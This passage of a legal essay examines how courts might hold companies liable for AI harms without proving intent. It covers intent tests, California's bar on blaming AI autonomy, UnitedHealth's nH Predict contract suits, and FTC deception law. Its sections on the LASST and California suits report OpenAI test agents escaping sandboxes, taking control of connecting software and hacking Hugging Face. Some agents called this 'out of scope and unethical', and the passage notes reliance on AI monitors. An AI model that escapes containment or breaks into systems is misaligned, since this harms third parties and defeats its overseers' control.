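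These results are fair evidence that an agent's conduct can be purposeful in the way that matters when judging a human. They cover only two kinds of task, and an AI coding tool designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering. Among the factors, autonomy and persistence are signs that a system was pursuing something, while opacity and context are reasons for making it easier to hold a company liable and have no bearing on whether the system intended anything. A court that relied on opacity and context would be making a policy choice, which Gervais and Nay accept because they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. They add that a system could meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law, where they would not attribute a guilty mind to a machine.

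Computer scientists have tried to define intent more exactly. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer one definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intended a result if, had that result been certain whatever the agent did, another action would have served the agent at least as well. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates intends the injury, because he would have no reason to steer at the neighbour if the neighbour were certain to be hit anyway. A getaway driver who hits a pedestrian in his path does not intend to, because he would take the same road even if the pedestrian were certain to be hit anyway.

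For an AI agent, an investigator could approximate this by rerunning the same model under altered conditions. Agents that broke into a server might not do so if they already had the data it held, which would show that they broke in to get it. The investigator would need the exact version of the model, a copy of its environment and many repeated runs. The definition covers only purpose. Under the *Restatement*, the getaway driver intended the injury because he knew it was practically certain, and a claimant who relied on that wider meaning would need different proof.

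Mukherjee and Chang use a system's features in a different way, as evidence about the people who made it. Their "operational agency" proposal has three parts:

| Feature of the system | What it stands for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goals that its makers trained it to pursue | Intent | Reward functions (the scoring rules used in training) and the data chosen to adapt the model |
| Its ability to predict outcomes | Foresight | Logged warnings, risk scores, training data |
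| Its safeguards | Care | Design records, missing or weak controls |

If developers rewarded a model for getting round copyright protections, the reward would be direct evidence that they intended infringement. A goal such as maximising user engagement whatever the consequences might show only recklessness or negligence. This is the most practical of the proposals because it draws conclusions about people from documents that a court can order a company to hand over.

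The foresight part is the riskiest. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a model on data reflecting a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it, though they leave the limits for courts to settle. Large language models train on much of the public internet, which describes almost every risk. A broad reading would treat their developers as knowing about nearly all of them, and the knowledge requirement would disappear. Logs are better evidence, but a warning that nobody read shows only constructive knowledge, meaning that the company could have found out about the risk.

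### A presumption of intent

Ayres and Balkin would avoid the search for a state of mind altogether. Their argument has five premises:

1. Liability in many fields depends on intention, and AI programs have none, so unchanged rules could favour anyone who uses a program in place of a person.
2. The law already has two ways of dealing with actors whose intentions are missing or hard to know. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold them to a standard of conduct whatever they intended.
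3. Where the law insists on a person's actual state of mind, the best justification is that this protects human liberty.
4. AI programs have no liberty to protect.
5. The people behind a program are the ones responsible for it, and they should not owe less care because they replaced a human agent with a program.

They conclude that courts should treat an AI program as having intended whatever results were reasonably foreseeable. If a claim against a human would require proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program should instead be judged by whether they acted reasonably. Where the law sets a higher standard, as it does for trustees and others who must act in someone else's interest, that standard should also apply to AI.

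The third and fourth premises rest on free speech cases. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, and the state convicted him of stalking without proving that he had any idea they were threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove at least recklessness. Justice Kagan explained that people who are unsure what the law allows may censor themselves, and that requiring a culpable state of mind gives lawful speech more room. Ayres and Balkin reply that fear of prosecution does not make a program censor itself. They add that the interests of people who want to read what an AI produces are no reason to excuse the program, just as readers' enjoyment is no reason to excuse a malicious libel.

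The argument is persuasive about programs but much less so about their owners. Ayres and Balkin insist that people are the real parties in every dispute about AI, and people can be deterred from speaking. Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot about a senator's record and posts its false answer in good faith. Under existing law, the senator can win only by proving that the blogger knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin would also make users liable for publishing what they reasonably should have known was false. That would give human speakers less protection, and a US court would probably hold it unconstitutional when the subject is a public figure.

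Ayres and Balkin's presumption also presents a difficulty in criminal trials. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the judge had told a murder jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury might have thought that the defendant had to disprove his own intent. Ayres and Balkin's presumption is about the program, but a prosecutor would likewise use it to replace proof of a mental element. A legislature can rewrite an offence to require only negligence, but if it keeps the requirement of intent, the prosecution must still prove it.

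The presumption is also broader than the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite for it. The tort rule covers only results that the person knows are substantially certain, while the presumption extends to results that are merely foreseeable, which is the test for negligence. In the home-care case, a client would have to prove that the wrong cuts were foreseeable before the presumption could help her. She could then win a negligence claim without it, so its effect would be to give her access to the harsher consequences of intentional wrongdoing.

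Gervais and Nay object from the other side. They class Ayres and Balkin with writers who deny that AI can have intentions and trace all responsibility to humans, a view they think underestimates how often the law constructs intent. But Ayres and Balkin would construct intent too, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a court should examine how the particular system behaved or apply one presumption to all systems. A presumption would be cheaper for claimants, who would not need logs or experts to establish intent, but it would treat a simple scheduling program and a highly autonomous agent alike.

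Ayres and Balkin's proposal makes most sense as advice to legislators. They mention a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have removed the mental element from securities violations unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Such a statute openly changes the elements of the claim, so nobody has to pretend that a program had intent.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

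California has chosen a more limited reform. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The defendant can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's share of the fault. A hospital facing a claim over an AI system's wrong diagnosis could argue that the patient would have died anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the vendor had concealed a flaw. It could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the system made the decision by itself.

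An element is something the claimant must prove, and a defence is a reason the defendant should escape liability anyway. Suppose a statute stopped dog owners from pleading that the dog had acted by itself. If a dog dug up a neighbour's flowerbeds, the neighbour could claim compensation more easily, but a prosecutor who charged the owner with deliberate damage would still have to prove that the owner wanted the dog to dig.

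Read this way, section 1714.46 helps most with claims that have no mental element, where a company could otherwise have used the AI's independence as an excuse. If a claim requires knowledge, a company that says "we did not know" is denying an element of the claim. Legislators could have written the statute to treat a developer as knowing whatever its AI does, but they did not.

### The LASST suit

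A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may test that reading. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

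According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system "to be accessed". The part about causing access is wider than the federal Act, under which Amazon failed to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. If a company starts a test and its agents enter another network, the company has arguably caused the access, and section 1714.46 bars it from arguing in defense that the agents acted autonomously.

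The remaining requirement is "knowingly", which in the California Penal Code means knowing the relevant facts. A defendant need not know that the conduct is illegal. LASST must therefore show that OpenAI knew it was entering other people's computers, or causing its agents to enter them, without permission. The complaint offers two ways to do so. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

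Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint supports its allegation about the agents with METR's finding that some agents, in their recorded reasoning, described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a person had written that, it would be strong evidence of knowledge. To use it against OpenAI, a court would have to accept that a model can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as the developer's, and section 1714.46 provides for neither.

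The allegation about the staff depends on dates. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a flaw in the software linking the test environment to the outside, and they took administrator control of that software on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as being that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control.

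If that is right, OpenAI had more warning than a company facing its first such incident, but the warning is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. To prove wilful blindness, LASST would have to show that somebody at OpenAI believed further intrusions were highly probable and deliberately avoided checking. Messages between staff from 5 to 11 July would probably be the most important evidence in the case.

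LASST must also show that it has the right to sue. California's hacking statute lets the owner of an affected computer bring a claim, and Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), provided the work served the organisation's existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit.

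OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. One of LASST's claims might survive even if the court finds that OpenAI knew nothing, because the Unfair Competition Law also prohibits practices that are unfair but otherwise legal. Lotz reports that the complaint calls it unfair in itself to impose the costs of unsafe decisions on outsiders.

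LASST seeks a court order, rather than damages, forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. After another break-in, however, OpenAI could again say that it did not know. An order requiring particular safeguards, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, would let a court check compliance without asking what anyone at OpenAI knew.

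## Broken promises to customers about who decides

LASST's suit depends on what people at OpenAI knew. A customer who sues for breach of contract usually doesn't have to prove what the company knew. She has to prove that she had a contract, that the company broke one of its terms, and that the breach caused her a loss. The court compares what the company promised with what it did, and the company's reasons rarely matter.

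Suppose a removal firm promises that two people will carry a piano but sends only one, who drops it. Whether the second worker was ill or the firm wanted to save his wages, the firm has broken its promise and owes the same sum. The American Law Institute's summary of US contract law therefore describes contract liability as strict liability. If a company promises only "reasonable efforts", a court has to judge how hard it tried. A company that states flatly who will do a job can't defend itself by showing that it tried.

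In a promised-process claim, the plaintiff alleges that the defendant said it would handle decisions or safety in a certain way and then did otherwise. If a company tells customers that people make its decisions but lets software make them, the customers do not have to show that the software intended anything or that anyone knew its answers were wrong.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The most closely watched claim of this kind is against the US health insurer UnitedHealth over Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Gene Lokken, a member from Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle and then needed nursing and rehabilitation, known as post-acute care. According to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), UnitedHealth stopped covering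 that care after about 19 days. After Lokken died, his estate sued in November 2023 with other patients and families who describe similar refusals.

In its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms, UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The plaintiffs allege that those decisions were instead made by a model called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. The plaintiffs also say that UnitedHealth called the estimates recommendations but disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them.

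The complaint also alleges that the model has a 90% error rate, a figure repeated in the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's summary, *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials and won 180, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. UnitedHealth disputes the figure. The contract claim does not depend on it, because letting a model decide breaks a promise that clinicians will decide, even if every denial was medically correct.

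UnitedHealth denies that it broke the promise. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how its subsidiary naviHealth reviews cases. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, she passes the case to one of about 122 doctors, the only people allowed to deny cover. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing her case, but UnitedHealth says the doctors do not rely on it.

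Much may therefore depend on what it means to "make" a decision. UnitedHealth broke its promise if no clinician looked at a patient's file, but kept it if a doctor read the notes and reached her own view, even if the model influenced the date of the review. The answer is less clear if a doctor signed every denial but the company punished staff who disagreed with the model's estimate. The plaintiffs can point out that UnitedHealth promised decisions based on "the appropriateness of care", which a clinician cannot judge if she must follow a prediction. UnitedHealth can answer that it never promised its clinicians would work without software. No court has ruled on this yet.

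### Why two of the seven claims survived

Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* dated 13 February 2025. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give them a remedy, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth had used a model to deny care.

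He first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue. Patients must normally take a Medicare dispute through a four-level appeals process before going to court, and none of them had finished it. Tunheim excused them. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level, so that nobody could get a final decision.

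The larger obstacle was preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, because all seven of the plaintiffs' claims were state claims. Congress made the federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace almost all state law on those plans. Under the test Tunheim applied, a state claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose.

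| Claim | What the court would have had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | Survived |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | Survived |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping money unfairly) | Which care UnitedHealth should have paid for | Dismissed |
| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict, were reasonable | Dismissed |
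| Negligence per se (using breach of a statute to prove negligence), Oregon | Whether UnitedHealth assessed claims by reasonable standards | Dismissed |
| Unfair insurance practices, Minnesota | Whether UnitedHealth assessed claims by reasonable standards | Dismissed |
| Unfair competition, California | Whether UnitedHealth assessed claims by reasonable standards | Dismissed |

Medicare rules already govern what plans must cover and how insurers make coverage decisions. The five dismissed claims would have required the court to judge those matters under state law. The two contract claims required it only to read UnitedHealth's documents and apply basic contract principles to determine whether the company had done what it said.

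Tunheim's ruling is only indirect evidence about claims that don't require proof of a state of mind, because he didn't sort the claims that way. He dismissed the Oregon claim, which required no proof of intent. He wrote that the bad faith claim did "seem" at first to depend on UnitedHealth's motives, but he dismissed it because the court would also have had to decide whether the denials were reasonable. A court can decide a contract claim by comparing a document with what happened. That kept the contract claim clear of federal regulation here, and it also lets a claimant win without knowing what anybody at the company was thinking.

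In June 2025, Judge Tunheim refused UnitedHealth permission to seek reconsideration, but he confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the plan's terms.

### The discovery order of March 2026

A patient who receives a denial letter cannot tell whether a doctor or a model made the decision. The plaintiffs therefore needed UnitedHealth's internal records, which they could get only through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence. UnitedHealth proposed starting discovery with whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and seeking judgment on that question before discovery continued. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this plan in September 2025. On 9 March 2026 she ruled on seven groups of documents and questions in her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

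| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Records about types of facility where naviHealth does not use the tool |
| Development of nH Predict | Its design, goals and expected benefits, and the names of the people involved | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
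| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI used on post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of people who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
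| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending cover | Names of clinicians involved in notices to 300 members of the proposed class, and of the people who trained staff on nH Predict | Names of the thousands of other clinicians |

Some of this material concerns motive, which a contract claim does not require, but it can still help show what happened. If UnitedHealth predicted savings from shorter stays and then disciplined coordinators who allowed longer ones, a jury might infer that the clinicians were not really deciding. Elkins also allowed documents from before UnitedHealth began using the tool in July 2019, because a change in practice could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after that. The plaintiffs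 give the figures as 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with their account, but it could also have happened because the company's doctors began applying stricter criteria.

Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, attribute the order's scope to the claim, which asked whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* suggests that courts may order insurers to disclose the inner workings of such tools. The order only partly supports this, because the plaintiffs will learn what UnitedHealth built nH Predict to do but will not see its code. The staff records are probably more useful for a claim about who decided.

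Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days. The company said it could not gather nearly a decade of complex records in that time, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, and it received a 30-day extension and then another short one.

### The dispute over the price of the plan

The plaintiffs also have to show what the broken promise cost them. One of their measures is a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for a plan in which clinicians were supposed to decide. If people would pay $50 a month for a plan with that promise and $45 for the same plan without it, each member would have overpaid $60 a year, whether or not UnitedHealth ever refused her anything.

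UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, asks permission to answer this with the filed rate doctrine. Under the doctrine, a customer cannot recover the difference between a rate that a regulator approved and the rate it might have approved without the misconduct. Each year a Medicare Advantage insurer submits a bid to the federal agency that runs Medicare, which approves or rejects its rates. UnitedHealth adds that many of its members pay no premium.

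The plaintiffs opposed the request, mainly because they had disclosed their price theory years earlier. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) also cites a 2023 decision from Tunheim's own court, which held that the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. If UnitedHealth never told Medicare that a model was replacing its clinicians, that decision could help the plaintiffs considerably. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence on 1 September. She did not decide whether it would succeed.

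The defence matters because UnitedHealth Group also disputes the other obvious measure of loss, the cost of the care that patients went without. Its *Letter from Defendants* (2025) argued that damages could not depend on how much care the plan should have covered, because federal law governs coverage. The plaintiffs replied, in a letter filed in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2023), that the court did not need to review individual denials to value a plan that used AI in place of doctors. If UnitedHealth won both arguments, the plaintiffs might prove a breach but recover almost nothing.

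In August 2026 UnitedHealth told the court that nobody had yet given sworn testimony in the case and that trial was more than 18 months away, which means 2028. The plaintiffs' first expert reports were due on 14 October. The filings that Georgetown Law lists, up to 18 September 2026, include no decision on whether the plaintiffs may represent other members as a class.

### The Humana and Cigna suits

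Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans have sued over the same tool, nH Predict. They say they would not have enrolled, or would have paid less, if they had known that Humana used it in place of individual review. In its 2025 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky granted Humana's motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part.

The Kentucky judge separated the review process from its result more sharply than Tunheim did. Tunheim treated all the claims before him as disputes over benefits, so he had to excuse the unfinished appeals. The Kentucky judge held that the contract and good faith claims against Humana were not disputes over benefits, because members could prove them without showing that any denial was wrong. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a plan, including people who never filed an insurance claim. On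 the judge's reasoning, a customer's loss happens when she pays for a review that the company does not provide.

The Humana suit also shows why the choice of claim matters. Under Kentucky law, unjust enrichment requires bad faith, and the fraud claim requires that Humana had a duty to disclose its use of the model and that its silence induced members to act. The contract claim rests on the same facts but requires none of these.

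The suit against Cigna, another large insurer, involves a simpler program called PxDx, which compares a treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts for it. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs say their plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. Cigna has said that the program speeds up payments and that the reporting mischaracterised it. Doctors did sign these denials, so the dispute is over whether a 1.2-second review counts as a decision. Part of the suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, and a *Minute Order* (2026) sets a schedule for arguing class certification that runs until late February 2027.

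The Cigna plaintiffs had insurance through their employers. A federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs most such plans and displaces state claims that rest on a plan's terms. LexBlog describes a case in which a federal appeals court rejected a man's state claims because each depended on what his employer plan did or did not say. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs' contract claims survived because they relied on the insurer's documents, but under ERISA the same reliance defeats a state claim. Employees can enforce their plan's promises under ERISA itself, but they can generally recover only the benefits owed.

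### Companies can promise less

A company that makes no promise about who decides has no contractual duty on that point. After the UnitedHealth ruling, an insurer's easiest response may be to delete the sentence about physicians, or to add that it "may use automated tools". Contract liability would then fall only on companies that describe their process.

Rewriting a plan document changes only future promises. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs want to represent people denied care since November 2019, and new wording for next year's plan does not change what the company promised then. Withdrawing the promise may also be expensive. Insurers tell members that doctors decide because members care about it, and a competitor could advertise that its doctors still do. If members did not care, the promise would add little to the price, so the damages for breaking it would be small and the company would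 have little reason to delete it.

That reply works best for customers who compare plans and can switch. Few people read an Evidence of Coverage, and an employee usually takes the plan her employer chose. The implied duty of good faith does not solve this problem either, because courts use it to protect the bargain the parties made and are reluctant to add new terms. But a company cannot use its contracts to escape a statute that requires human review. In the long run, contract law will hold companies to the review they choose to offer, and any minimum has to come from legislation.

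### When good faith brings motive back

Most US states read a duty of good faith into contracts generally, though Texas does so only where a statute or a special relationship between the parties creates one. The states that recognise the duty disagree about what breaches it. California's highest court has held that objectively unreasonable conduct can breach it whatever the motive. Minnesota's courts describe bad faith as refusing to perform an obligation because of an ulterior motive, rather than an honest mistake. Under that definition, a company that misunderstood its own software would have a defence, and the claimant would again need evidence of what people were thinking. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs come from several states, so these differences could divide their proposed class. UnitedHealth has already argued that ordinary profit-seeking is not bad faith.

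Claimants can reduce the risk of having to prove motive by relying first on an express promise. They need the implied duty of good faith mainly for conduct that follows the promise's wording but defeats its purpose, such as having a doctor approve denials in batches without opening the files. The number of files and the time the doctor spent on each might be enough to prove unreasonable conduct, but in a state where motive matters, the claimant would need more evidence.

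### Arbitration

Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and often forbid group claims. The US Supreme Court has generally upheld such terms. Health care disputes can go to arbitration too. According to the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2026) in an antitrust suit, a federal judge sent some health providers' claims against the insurers Elevance and Aetna to arbitration on 4 March 2026. That suit did not involve AI or patients, but a similar clause could stop a case like the one against UnitedHealth before discovery.

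An arbitrator would still ask only what the company promised and what it did. But in practice, a member who lost $60 will not pay for experts to examine a model, and arbitrators usually order much less discovery than Elkins did. Not every company has an arbitration clause or relies on it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists 23 defences, none of which is arbitration. An arbitration clause binds only the parties to the contract, so a government agency can still sue.

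### The value of a missing nurse

In the home-care case, the agency's leaflet promised a nurse's review that never took place. If that promise is a term of the clients' contracts, the agency broke it 400 times. Unlike a fraud claim, a breach of contract claim would not require a client to show that the marketing manager knew the reviews were not happening. Payroll records and empty review files might be enough to prove the breach.

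She would first have to show that the leaflet is part of her contract, which is easier if the agreement she signed refers to it. The leaflet's statement is specific enough to be more than advertising talk, but the agency might point to a clause saying that the signed agreement contains all the terms. She has no contract claim if a public body provides the care without a contract, and she has none against the vendor, because it promised the clients nothing.

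Contract damages are meant to put a claimant where she would have been if the company had kept its promise. The 210 clients whose mistaken cuts a nurse would have caught can claim the value of their lost hours, such as what they paid someone else for the same help, if they can prove that the review would have helped them. The other 190 clients would have lost the same hours anyway, because 160 of the cuts were correct and a nurse would have missed the errors in the other 30. They could seek a token sum, or the difference in price between care with and without a nurse's review. If they pay nothing for their care, there may be no difference to recover.

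A court order might help the clients more than damages. A judge could require the agency to have a nurse review the 400 cuts and every new one, which would restore hours that clients still need. Judges hesitate to order services they would have to supervise, but they could check this one by asking for the nurse's records. The agency would have to obey for as long as its contracts contained the promise.

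## Public safety claims and published safety plans

A contract binds a company only to the people it made the contract with. Companies also describe their safety practices to everyone else, in advertisements, blog posts and app stores. Consumer protection law lets a public agency sue over misleading claims in those statements, usually without proving that anyone at the company knew the claims were false.

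### Deception without intent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in US commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers chose or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anybody, or that any particular customer believed the statement.

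In 2014, after reports that its employees had been looking up passengers' journeys, Uber announced that it closely monitored staff access to such data. The FTC alleged in 2017 that Uber had stopped using its monitoring system less than a year after introducing it, and Uber settled. The FTC's case depended on whether Uber did the monitoring, regardless of what the announcement's writer believed.

A factual claim also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Vague praise such as "world-class" is usually legally safe, because reasonable consumers do not treat it as a fact.

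State of mind becomes relevant again when the FTC seeks money. Unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, the agency must first obtain an order against it and then prove a form of constructive knowledge in court, by showing that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Only the FTC can sue under section 5. The US privacy group EPIC accused OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices in *In re OpenAI* (2024), but the FTC chooses which complaints to pursue.

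California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), on which LASST also relies, bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in the law of fraud, since courts ask only whether the practice is likely to deceive members of the public. The claimant's position depends heavily on who is suing:

| Claim | Who sues | Defendant's state of mind | Must someone have relied on the statement? | Money available |
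|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The person deceived | Knew it was false, or did not care | Yes | Damages |
| Section 5 deception | The FTC | Not needed for an order to stop | No | Refunds, usually with proof of constructive knowledge |
| UCL deception, public | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Not needed | No | Restitution, and up to $2,500 per violation |
| UCL deception, private | Someone who lost money or property | Not needed | Yes | Restitution |

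### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). He also called the company a public nuisance under a separate legal theory about dangerous activities.

The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public assurances about its testing. According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes (closed test environments) strong enough to hold the models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its barriers were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "ignored or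 missed" signs that its agents had already escaped.

The claim about oversight looks like the stronger part. Hundreds of OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, and by its own account OpenAI learned of it days later from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI will therefore struggle to show that it was watching the agents constantly. It might reply that software was monitoring them. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluators have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Whether that counts as oversight depends on what a reasonable reader would have understood, much as in the dispute over whether UnitedHealth's doctors "make" decisions.

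The claim about secure sandboxes is harder to judge, because an escape does not by itself make an earlier assurance misleading. But if agents had reached the internet by late May, as LASST alleges, any assurance that OpenAI repeated after it had signs of this would look much worse.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure supports the deception claim if OpenAI was reassuring the public while these incidents were happening. It is a poor measure of how dangerous the incidents were, since "loss of control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company.

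OpenAI can also dispute that its assurances were material. Someone paying for ChatGPT to plan holidays may not care how the company tests unreleased models. A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its files has more reason to care, because the assurances bear on how well the company understands and controls those agents. The deception claim protects people who might have believed the assurances. Hugging Face's losses did not come from believing OpenAI's publicity, so the claim is a poor fit for the victim of the attack.

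The main remedies California seeks in its suit against OpenAI are a court order to stop the unlawful practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

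The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted 80 incidents, the maximum for the two defendants would be $400,000. If she counted each misleading communication with a customer, the maximum could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in a UCL case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that large because the company had sent out so many misleading documents.

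OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack and strengthened its safeguards. The later reforms are a good argument against a sweeping court order, but neither they nor the other labs' difficulties make the earlier statements true. The other labs' difficulties might still affect how literally a reasonable reader would have taken a promise of secure testing.

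### Why plead knowledge that the claim doesn't need?

The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, testing models "it knew to be dangerous", and "deliberately" removing protections during experiments. The UCL's test for deception does not require knowledge or intent. The phrase "ignored or missed" fits that test better because it covers both a company that saw the warning signs and one that did not.

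There are still practical reasons to allege knowledge. A judge setting a UCL penalty must consider whether the misconduct was wilful, along with its seriousness, its duration and the defendant's assets, so evidence of knowledge could raise the penalty even though liability does not require it. Such evidence also matters more if part of the case rests on silence, because a company has less of a duty to disclose a danger it does not know about. The risk for Bonta is that the case becomes an argument about what OpenAI's staff believed, which a UCL claim allows him to avoid.

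Bonta will need internal records in any event to prove what the monitoring consisted of. Unlike the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, a state attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

### The eight-state suits over ChatGPT

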